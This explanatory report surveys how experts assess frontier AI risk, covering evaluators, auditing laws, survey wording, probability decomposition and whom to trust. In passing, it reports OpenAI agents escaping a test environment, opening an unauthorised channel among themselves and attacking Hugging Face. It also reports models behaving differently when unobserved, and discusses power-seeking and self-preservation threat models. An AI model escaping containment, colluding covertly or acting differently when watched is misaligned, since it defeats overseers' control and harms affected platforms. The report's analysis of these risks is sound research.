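# How experts form judgements about frontier AI risk when there is no settled consensus

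## What is being judged, and which parts of a settled practice are missing

Frontier AI risk assessment means judging how likely the most capable AI systems are to cause very large-scale harm, and whether the precautions around a particular system are good enough. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a general-purpose model or system as frontier AI if it performs at least as well as the best ones did a year earlier, so the set of systems changes as the field advances. The work is new and has no accepted procedure for getting from evidence to a verdict, so most conclusions rest on expert judgement, meaning a specialist's own weighing of the evidence.

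Catastrophic risk, the chance of harm on a very large scale, has no single threshold. California law, as paraphrased in CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, refers to a single event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in theft or property damage through a cyberattack or the activity of an autonomous system. Some surveys of AI researchers use human extinction as the threshold instead. The same person could consistently give a high probability to the first and a very low one to the second, so an estimate is of little use unless the person giving it states the threshold.

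Experts make two sorts of judgement about frontier AI risk. A forecast answers a question such as "How likely is an AI catastrophe by 2040?" An assessment answers the question "Does this model, with these safeguards, pose acceptable risk?" The forecast depends on systems that nobody has built yet and on what companies and governments will do with them. The assessment concerns one system that exists, but it also requires a value judgement about how much risk is acceptable. An evaluator may think today's model is too weak to do much damage and still expect disaster from its successors.

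The probability in a forecast of this kind is a degree of belief. When an insurer gives a driver a 5% chance of an accident this year, the figure summarises what happened to many similar drivers, but there is no comparable set of worlds that built advanced AI. A forecaster who says 10% is reporting how strongly she expects the event. This is usually interpreted as a bet, in which she would consider $10 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if the event occurs. Such numbers must still obey the rules of probability, and anyone who states enough of them on questions that resolve can be scored. A single one is very hard to refute. Suppose one expert gives a 2% chance of catastrophe by 2035, another gives 30%, and no catastrophe occurs by then. The first had given that outcome a probability of 0.98 and the second 0.70, a ratio of 1.4, so someone who had trusted the two equally should now favour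 the first by only 58 to 42.

### Who makes the judgements, and in what form

Most assessments begin inside the company that built the model. Its risk staff test the model and compare the results with capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which the company has said stronger safeguards or further assessment are needed. A typical threshold is the ability to give real help to someone making a biological weapon. The company often publishes a "system card" of evaluation results with a new model, but NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that it can give little detail about how it reached them.

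Developers also write documents that contain an argument, such as risk reports and safety cases. In a risk report, a developer argues how much risk its models pose and why. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and the car industry, health care and high-rise building have since adopted them. Safety cases put the burden of proof on the developer, who must show that risk is below an acceptable threshold. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) endorses that burden for advanced AI, but concedes that gaps in the science rule out full safety cases for models significantly more advanced than those that existed at the time.

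An evaluator is a person or body, inside or outside the developer, that assesses an AI system or the developer's claims about it. One of the best-known outside evaluators is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an American nonprofit founded in 2022 by Beth Barnes, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind. According to Business Standard, METR tests how far AI systems can carry out long tasks, break into computers or undermine their own evaluations. It has also reviewed a risk report by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed, according to Brundage and colleagues. Forecasts mostly come from other people, who answer surveys or compete in tournaments as part of panels of AI researchers or generalist forecasters.

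Brundage and colleagues also distinguish between terms that people confuse in public debate. Evaluation is any activity that measures or characterises a system or the organisation behind it. Verification means confirming that a specific claim is true. In an audit, a qualified party uses a systematic, evidence-based process to give assurance that stated information is accurate or that an organisation meets the applicable standards. Unlike an evaluation, which can start from curiosity alone, an audit needs a claim to check or a standard to apply.

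### What a certifier or an auditor can lean on

Older professions use judgement too. One lesson Brundage and colleagues draw from financial audit is that an auditor's professional judgement is indispensable. But auditors and aircraft certifiers work within a settled practice, with past failures to count, feedback on earlier decisions, accepted tests, recognised qualifications and an agreed level of tolerable risk. Frontier AI has some of these in part and others hardly at all.

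Aviation built its record of failures from accidents. American law made a degree of certification mandatory in 1926, and the authorities raised their standards considerably after crashes such as the one over the Grand Canyon in 1956. Medicine followed a similar course, with the United States requiring approval before sale only after a 1937 drug disaster killed over 100 people. AI's record is still thin. In 2026 agents built by OpenAI escaped an isolated test environment, found an unauthorised way to communicate with one another, and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face over several days. METR investigated together with Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI. Aviation engineers treat near-misses as warnings of eventual failure, and AI incidents like this one can serve the same purpose, but it is harder to turn them into a probability. An aviation analyst can compare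 near-misses with actual crashes to learn how often one leads to the other. There has never been a lasting loss of human control over AI, so no such ratio exists. The systems also change so fast that last year's incidents may involve models that nobody runs any more.

Professions differ in how quickly they find out whether a judgement was right. Penetration testers, who attack a client's network with permission, know within days whether they got in. Financial auditors may wait years, until a collapse such as Enron's or Wirecard's exposes a bad opinion. Someone who declares a model acceptably safe may never find out whether they were right, because a release can pass without incident through luck as well as sound judgement. The system being judged also changes. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They found that, as of December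 2025, outside assessments were one-off, and companies frequently updated systems without giving evaluators renewed access.

Evaluators themselves say that the field lacks accepted tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results reveal much beyond the settings in which researchers tested the model. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively, and that evaluations become less accurate as systems grow more complex. Cotra (2026) took part in METR's Hugging Face investigation but writes in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent" and sees no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems might try to undermine human control.

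If a system passes *n* independent trials without a failure, a statistician can rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate above roughly 3/*n*. Thirty thousand clean trials would support a claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000. The calculation assumes that the trials resemble real use and that the system behaves the same way in trials and in use. Evaluators now doubt the second assumption in particular, and running more trials does not resolve that doubt. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that models are becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" where they believe nobody is watching.

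The tests still have value. Mallen also told NPR that there is now "pretty strong evidence" that current AI systems do not game their tasks to pursue a very long-term goal beyond the task itself. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, another research nonprofit, ranked evaluation results among the industry's best evidence about safety. Tests provide stronger evidence that a model can do something than that it cannot or will not, but judging a model acceptably safe usually requires the second kind of evidence.

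Evaluators often lack time as well as method. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days to evaluate the Astra model. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and in the end received four business days. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

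The people who do this work also have no recognised qualification comparable to an accountant's licence, though Brundage and colleagues recommended that the field set up an accreditation programme. Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom campaigns for independent verification, estimates that only a few dozen organisations worldwide do the work. METR had around 35 employees when Barnes said that it was short of talent rather than money. In a field this small, it is hard to find experts who are independent of the AI companies. Robin Bloomfield, a safety engineer who has worked on both nuclear plants and AI evaluation, told NPR that anyone with the right knowledge has probably crossed paths with the companies. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them.

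The lack of an agreed level of tolerable risk is perhaps the largest gap, because better science alone would not fill it. In aviation, experts agreed on a figure of 10⁻⁹, or one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) points out that no major jurisdiction has set acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI, and argues that engineers cannot set them on their own because this requires a public decision. The risk management framework of NIST, the American standards agency, does not assign specific tolerances either, according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025). Two evaluators might therefore agree on every fact about a model, and even on a one-in-100,000 chance of disaster each year, and still reach opposite verdicts because only one of them finds that chance tolerable.

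The older professions are imperfect models. Before the Boeing 737 MAX disasters, the regulator had left too much certification to the manufacturer, and financial auditors failed badly when a few large clients supplied most of their income. Even so, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) found the literature on domestic safety regulation "quite optimistic" that AI can build on proven frameworks. Cotra thinks the talk of auditing is premature. She argues that companies' claims about loss of control are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, and that the field first needs far more published evidence. Her objection is strong for loss of control but weaker for narrower questions, such as whether a company ran the tests it reported or protects its models from theft, which an auditor with enough access could check today.

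### Laws and pledges that call for outside evaluation

Governments have begun regulating frontier AI before the science has settled. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026) describes their position as an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench ineffective rules, while delaying may leave society exposed. California's first frontier AI law, SB 53 of 2025, responded to that dilemma by making developers disclose their safety practices, which generates evidence for later policy. The measures of 2026 go further by calling on outside evaluators to judge.

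The federal measure, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, has the least force. It is a single page of voluntary commitments, signed on September 29, 2026, by President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check that the controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a committee of the board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method. The companies are to meet regularly and develop standards among themselves. A federal "Super Intelligence Force", which Trump announced on October 4, is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

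California has started by regulating AI auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on September 9, 2026, which Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes. AB 1405 creates a state registry and, from January 1, 2029, bars unregistered auditors from auditing compliance with state law. It also forbids auditors from reviewing their own earlier work. SB 813 adds a voluntary upper tier of "independent verification organizations", which must show the state that they have expertise in assessing AI risk. Neither law requires developers to commission an audit, but under SB 813 a completed audit becomes relevant evidence if someone sues over harm. An executive order of September 18 brought some deadlines forward by about a year, and the state must now publish its criteria for the upper tier by May 1, 2027.

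In November, a California state report recommended that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment (summarised in Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). CalMatters reports that the state would also license auditors and might assign them to companies, so that developers would no longer choose their own. The proposals are not binding until the legislature acts (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*), and legislators could not introduce new bills until December 7.

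Illinois is the first American state to require audits of frontier AI developers, under SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. According to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*, the law's strictest requirements apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. From 2028 these companies must publish a safety framework and hire independent third parties to audit their compliance with it every year. Until then, no American developer is required to have such an audit, and the European Union's AI Act only recommends outside evaluators. The Illinois law leaves each developer to define, in its own framework, the thresholds at which a model could pose catastrophic risk.

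TechNet, an industry coalition, objected to that arrangement, saying the state would make private firms reach "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. Representative Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the House, replied that small specialist firms and the large international accounting firms could do the work, as CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports. His answer addresses the supply of auditors but not the lack of a standard. An accounting firm can establish whether a developer kept to its own framework, but accounting offers no rule for deciding whether the framework's thresholds are low enough.

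## Writing a risk question that experts can answer alike

Two experts who give different probabilities of an AI catastrophe may disagree about AI, or they may have answered different questions. A usable question therefore specifies the outcome, the date by which it must happen, the conditions the respondent should assume, and the format of the answer. Leaving any of these unspecified can change the result severalfold.

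### Outcome, date and conditions

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (generalists with a strong measured record on short-range questions). *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, its report on the May and June 2026 round, found that the median expert gave a 62% probability to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave 2% to an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the world's population by 2050, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. With the same panel and deadline, the higher threshold cut the estimate by a factor of about 30. A headline writer could call either number the experts' estimate of an AI disaster.

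Joining two kinds of harm with "or" also makes it unclear which one a respondent expects. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an MIT study, gives more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss as examples of a catastrophic outcome, so a respondent can report a high chance of catastrophe while expecting nobody to die.

A question can use precise numbers and still leave unclear what it means for AI to cause an event. The Institute defines a large catastrophe as the death, within five years, of more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of that period. Yet in their written reasons, some forecasters argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that one without AI is hard to imagine, while others treated the main non-AI routes as separate risks. If a terrorist group used a chatbot for part of its work on a pathogen,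 the two groups of forecasters might well classify the resulting pandemic differently. The question could state a test, for example that the event would not have happened without the AI system.

A definition works if strangers can agree afterwards whether the event occurred. The same panel estimated when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The Forecasting Research Institute ruled that this did not count, because the models were already public. Any forecaster could have predicted that ruling from the question's wording, though it may look pedantic.

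Dates and conditions matter just as much for the catastrophe estimates. The Institute asked for some of these estimates without assumptions about AI progress and for others under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks.

| Median probability of an AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
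|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, no assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Superforecasters, no assumption about progress | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| Experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The lowest and highest expert figures in the table differ by a factor of 125, though they come from the same panel in the same survey. Experts and superforecasters differ by only a factor of two or three at each date.

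Stating the condition also makes it easier to see what experts disagree about. Suppose two experts both put the risk by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, and ignore anything in between. If one thinks rapid progress is 20% likely and the other thinks it is 80% likely, their overall estimates are 3.6% and 8.4%. They differ only on how likely rapid progress is, so they have no reason to debate how dangerous each kind of progress would be.

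Risk questions also often leave out whether people will react to the danger. Some of the Institute's forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. A respondent who imagines AI development continuing without interference should give a higher number than one who expects governments to step in, even if they agree about the technology. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of an audience at Harvard that borrowed a question from an earlier poll of AI researchers and added a parenthesis containing the word "unimpeded". The audience's mean estimate of extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5%, against 16.2% among the researchers. But the audience had chosen to attend, it answered in ranges rather than exact numbers, and more than two years had passed between the surveys, so nobody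 can tell afterwards how much of the gap came from the added word.

### Three wordings and two dates in the AI Impacts surveys

The researchers' figure came from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace's research project AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. AI Impacts collected the fourth round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian news site Portfolio.hu reports that the team wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. It received 2,052 responses (10%) and analysed 1,580 after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. Staff of the frontier AI companies are probably underrepresented, since those companies now publish less at such venues.

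Each respondent saw one of three versions of the main risk question, chosen at random. In the general version, respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second version covered the same outcomes, but only if caused by human inability to control advanced AI. The third was the same as the general version but was limited to the next 100 years.

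Both narrower versions describe part of what the general version covers, so neither should get a higher probability. But AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that in 2023 the median was 10% for the wording about control and 5% for both the general wording and the wording with a deadline. Different people answered each version, so no individual gave contradictory answers, but the groups were random samples of the same population. Perhaps mentioning lost control made disaster seem more likely by giving respondents a concrete story. People's preference for round numbers may also have contributed, because it allows a small shift in opinion to move the median from 5% straight to 10%.

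Clumping also affects the headline result of the 2024 round. The median answer to the general wording doubled from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across the 1,489 answers to all three wordings, the mean was 18.2%. About 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. If two more people in every hundred had answered 5% instead of 10%, the median would have dropped below 10%. The share of researchers who give at least a given probability is a steadier measure, although it also depends on the wording. In the 2023 round, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* found that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the question.

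Even the general wording does not fully specify the outcome. Grace acknowledges that nobody knows how much of the probability respondents assign to literal extinction and how much to disempowerment, though she sees some evidence that the extinction share is low. A newspaper that reports the 2024 result as "a 10% chance that AI kills everyone" misstates the question the researchers answered.

The survey's forecasts of AI progress contain a still larger inconsistency. The survey defines high-level machine intelligence as the point at which machines can do every task better and more cheaply than humans. In the 2024 round, the estimated chance of this reached 50% in 2042. When respondents were asked instead when every occupation could be automated, the 50% date was 2098, 56 years later. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, and the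 second date should be no later than the first. The gap was even wider in 2023, when the dates were 2047 and 2116.

According to Portfolio.hu, the survey team is not sure why the gap is so large but thinks definitions and framing may contribute. Sandkühler and colleagues point to two differences between the questions. Only the question about machine intelligence told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and only the question about occupations followed a series of questions about particular jobs. Someone who has just thought about surgeons may find it harder to imagine machines doing everything. Anyone who quotes 2042 as the date by which researchers expect AI to replace human work is using the answer to only one of these two questions.

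*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a survey newer than the 2024 round favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In the AI Impacts round, 34% said that slower global progress would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% preferred faster progress, and 29% preferred the current pace. Opinion may have moved since, but different surveys with different questions cannot show by how much.

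### Does the question presuppose the danger?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take part in the 2023 round but declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would eventually exist, which not every researcher accepts. He thought almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and later regretted it. He objected that respondents were being asked to speculate about extinction when the survey named no mechanism for it.

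Dietterich is right about the questions that assume such machines will exist. A researcher who thinks they have a 20% chance of ever existing, and a 10% chance of causing disaster if they do, would have to answer "10%" although her overall estimate for that route is 2%. The remedy is to ask also how likely the machines are to exist, and to publish both probabilities. His objection has less force against the three wordings about extinction or disempowerment, which mention only future AI advances, so someone who thinks the whole idea absurd can answer zero. Van Erven's complaint does apply to those three, because each respondent has to invent her own route to disaster.

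AI Impacts mostly answers a separate criticism, that worried researchers were more likely to take part. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. About 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few sceptics could have dropped out partway. Half of the respondents read about everyday harms such as misinformation before any mention of extinction. Women responded at about two-thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, but they made up only about a tenth of those invited. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates also responded less often and gave higher risk estimates, so their lower response rate would push the result down.

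Committed campaigners did not produce the 2023 median of 5%. The most persuasive evidence is that respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. However, people who have barely thought about a subject are also the most likely to be influenced by a question's wording, so this finding makes Dietterich's worry about wording slightly more serious.

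Dietterich also doubts that most respondents carry out a careful risk analysis, and Grace does not really dispute this. She calls the forecasts rough estimates but defends them because many people used to say that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and a survey can refute that even if none of its numbers are accurate.

A team at University College London avoided suggesting answers by asking over 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports that only about 3% of the 3,718 answers analysed named existential risk. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse with 9.9%, misinformation with 8.8% and the effect on jobs with 7.1%. Karanam concludes in her subtitle that researchers are not concerned about the existential threat.

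That conclusion goes too far, because a question about the greatest worry measures what comes to mind first. A researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance may still worry most about deepfakes, which are already here. AI Impacts found a similar ranking with prompted questions, so the two surveys conflict much less than the headlines about them do. In its 2024 round, 83% of respondents said AI making false information easier to spread was cause for substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals.

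An open question also moves some of the interpretation from the respondent to the person who sorts the answers. Karanam did most of that sorting by hand, and she acknowledges that her team's judgement shaped the categories. They separate "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) from existential risk. Merging the three would give at most 8%, and less if some answers fall under more than one heading. The response rate was 4%, according to AI Impacts, which runs the rival survey. Open questions help researchers discover which harms a prompted survey should include, but they cannot supply a probability.

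### Percentages, odds and predicted votes

The format of an answer can matter even more than its subject. In a follow-up to its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median answer in percentages was 5%. In another version, respondents first read examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then answered in the form "1 in X". According to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, these estimates were lower by a factor of 750,000, which implies a median of about 1 in 15 million.

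One explanation is that people treat a percentage scale as a row of whole numbers, on which 1% is the smallest answer above zero. Such a scale has no natural place for a risk of 1 in 100,000, the kind of figure that regulators of dangerous industries care about. Grace doubts that this explains the researchers' answers. She argues that someone who believes the chance is one in a million and wants a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents also gave 10% or 50%, which are very unlikely to be distorted versions of a tiny number. She adds that, to her knowledge, researchers have observed the effect only once, and that respondents who had thought hard about AI's social impact gave estimates similar to or somewhat higher than those of other respondents.

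Her argument is stronger for the middle of the distribution than for the lower end, where she agrees that many answers of 0% and 1% might stand for tiny fractions. The experiment does not show which format is more accurate. It changed the answer scale and supplied examples of very rare events at the same time, so examples such as lightning may have lowered the estimates, just as the percentage scale may have raised them. It also tested members of the public, not AI specialists. A cautious questioner would show each respondent their answer in both forms, "5%, or 1 in 20", and ask whether they still mean it.

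The Institute had a different problem with format in 2025. It had asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would later say that the world most resembled a given scenario, but it first reported the results as probabilities. *Introducing LEAP* records that the Institute restored the original meaning after critics objected: the average expert thinks that 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario for 2030. A forecaster who is certain that the panel will split 23 to 77 gives the same answer as one who sees a 23% chance of a unanimous vote for rapid progress, but the two hold different views of the future.

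### Breaking the question into steps

If a question is too big to answer directly, an expert can divide it into premises, estimate the probability of each and multiply them. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did this in 2021 for the risk that AI systems will seek power in ways their makers never intended and permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He estimated each probability assuming that all the earlier premises were true.

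| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand the strategic situation | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than flawed ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
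| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about 5%, and Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. By the same reasoning, the fourth row gives a probability of about 14% for a milder outcome, a trillion-dollar disaster of this kind.

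Small changes in the probabilities can change the product a lot. If an expert raises each of the first five probabilities by ten percentage points, the product becomes 12%. If she lowers each by ten points, it becomes 1.8%. Few people could defend choosing 65% over 55% or 75% for any of these premises, so the result should be given as a range, with the top almost seven times the bottom. The same change in percentage points has a larger effect when the starting probability is lower. Moving premise 3 from 40% to 50% raises the product by a quarter, whereas moving premise 2 from 80% to 90% raises it by an eighth.

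The premises are also correlated, so an expert who judges each one separately will usually get too low a probability when she multiplies them. Suppose she thinks advanced AI is equally likely to prove hard or easy to control. If it is hard, she gives premises 3, 4 and 5 probabilities of 70%, 90% and 70%. If it is easy, she gives them 10%, 40% and 10%. Her averages are 40%, 65% and 40%, as in the table, and multiplying them with the other premises gives 5.1%. She should instead multiply within each case and then average, which gives 11%. If premise 3 is true, the hard case is seven times as likely as the easy one, so she should have raised premise 4 to 84% and, assuming premise 4 is true as well, premise 5 to 66%. Carlsmith's probabilities are conditional, which avoids this error in principle, but it is less clear that anyone can keep five assumptions in mind while judging a sixth.

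The number of steps in the argument also affects the estimate. Someone reluctant to go above 80% for any single premise will arrive at 33% with five premises and 11% with ten, whatever she thinks of the conclusion. A questioner who wanted a high number could instead list many separate routes to disaster, since respondents hesitate to call any route's probability zero and the small probabilities add up.

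Carlsmith's product covers only one route to disaster, in which AI systems seek power. The Institute's forecasters also mentioned engineered pathogens, autonomous weapons and a nuclear conflict that AI escalates, none of which requires that. One forecaster thought that deaths on such a scale would most plausibly involve human decisions, with AI in a supporting role. If these other routes had a combined probability of 5% and were independent of Carlsmith's, the chance of at least one disaster would be nearly 10%. The median expert in the Institute's survey also gave a figure of 5%, but this and Carlsmith's original 5% do not corroborate each other because they concern different outcomes. Carlsmith estimated the chance of permanent disempowerment by 2070, which need not kill a tenth of humanity. The survey covered mass death from any AI-related cause by 2100, which humanity could survive with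 its independence intact.

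## Deciding whose judgement to trust

Experts disagree enormously about AI risk. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, who considers it effectively zero. Most readers cannot check the technical reasoning behind either estimate, but they can ask whether anyone has the kind of experience that produces good judgement on such a question, and look for outward signs that one expert deserves more trust than another.

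### When experience produces good judgement

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman was known for documenting the errors of intuitive judgement, while his colleague in the field Gary Klein studied fire commanders whose rapid decisions turned out well. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for observable signs to predict what happens next, and the expert must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Chess masters and experienced firefighters meet both conditions, but stock pickers and long-range political forecasters do not, however many years of experience they have. Kahneman and Klein also warned that confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is sound, because people can feel just as sure when they have had no chance to learn the skill.

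Forecasts of AI catastrophe meet neither condition. Nobody has watched a series of such catastrophes and learned which signs precede them, and most forecasters will not live to find out whether their forecasts for 2100 were right. When an expert relies on explicit argument, other people can check its structure, but the numbers in it are usually intuitive. Carlsmith, for example, gave 40% to one of his premises without a calculation showing that it should be 40% rather than 30%.

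Experts can judge some parts of the problem much better than others. Professionals often have real skill at some tasks and little at others that seem to belong to the same job, which Kahneman and Klein called "fractionated expertise". AI risk combines tasks from at least five kinds of work, and the feedback differs greatly between them.

| Kind of knowledge | Where it bears on AI risk | Typical feedback | What it leaves open |
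|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | How systems gain abilities, and how far training controls their behaviour | Days to months, from experiments on existing models | Whether much more capable systems will behave the same way |
| Computer security | Whether an intruder could steal a model, or a model could break out of its test environment | Days, when an attack works or fails | Whether a model would try |
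| Biology | Whether AI advice would help someone make a pathogen, and how much harm it could do | Weeks or months in the laboratory, rarely any for pandemics | How soon AI will be able to give that advice |
| Forecasting | How to turn mixed evidence into a probability | Weeks to a few years | Technical mechanisms, and events decades away |
| Institutions | Whether companies and governments will notice a danger and act | Years, from earlier crises and regulations | How much time AI progress will leave them |

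Hardly anyone is strong in every relevant area. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, participants argued about whether an AI would bother to kill people in very remote places, whether humans would give AI control of critical systems, and whether regulation would work, according to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute. Experience of training neural networks helps little with any of these questions. Biosecurity experts can misjudge how fast AI will progress. Those the Institute surveyed expected AI to cross a threshold of biological skill only after 2030, but it did so in early 2025. Their views on what a person could do with such help may still be sound. A reader could therefore rely on them to judge how dangerous a capability is, and on someone else to judge when it is likely to arrive.

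### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) how a layperson could choose between experts who disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence: the arguments they offer for their own views and against their rivals', how many other experts agree with them, independent assessments of their expertise (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

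A layperson who cannot follow every argument can often tell whether an expert has answered the other side's objections or only repeated her own case. This test works fairly well for AI risk, because much of the dispute takes place in ordinary language. Anyone can understand the claim that people could always switch a dangerous system off, and the objection that a capable system might stop them. But an expert who answers objections fluently may simply have had more practice at debating.

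Counting the experts who endorse a claim overstates the evidence for it when their judgements aren't independent. If an independent reviewer would endorse a claim 80% of the time when it is true and 40% of the time when it is false, her endorsement doubles the odds that it is true. A follower who would endorse whatever his teacher says doesn't change the odds, and neither do a thousand such followers. In May 2023 many of the best-known people in AI signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They were certainly not all followers, but many of them had probably heard the same arguments, often from one another, so their signatures are weaker evidence than the same number of separate investigations would be.

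Credentials do not separate the two sides. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks, but LeCun rejects the other two's warnings. The award is excellent evidence of skill in machine learning, but that is only one of the areas in the table, and no comparable award or licence covers the whole problem. Readers can still compare experts' interests and track records, and ask whether those who doubt the danger have encountered the arguments for it, a question on which Field collected some data.

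### What 111 AI experts knew about AI safety

Field emailed the survey to 1,090 people and received 111 responses. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and the rest included about 100 doctoral students and members of the Cambridge fellowship in AI safety that funded the study. Respondents rated their familiarity with four concepts from machine learning and four from AI safety, from "never heard of it" to "know it well". They also rated their agreement with nine statements that Field drew from objections AI researchers had raised in earlier interviews.

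The answers formed two clusters. In the "controllable tool" cluster, respondents who thought that future AIs would have no goals of their own also tended to think that people could always turn them off and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. In the "uncontrollable agent" cluster, respondents who believed that advanced AIs will develop a drive for self-preservation also tended to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Respondents with the "tool" beliefs also wanted AGI sooner. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

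These clusters of opinion overlap. About 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both. Someone can consistently think that a danger deserves attention and that the loudest warnings exaggerate it.

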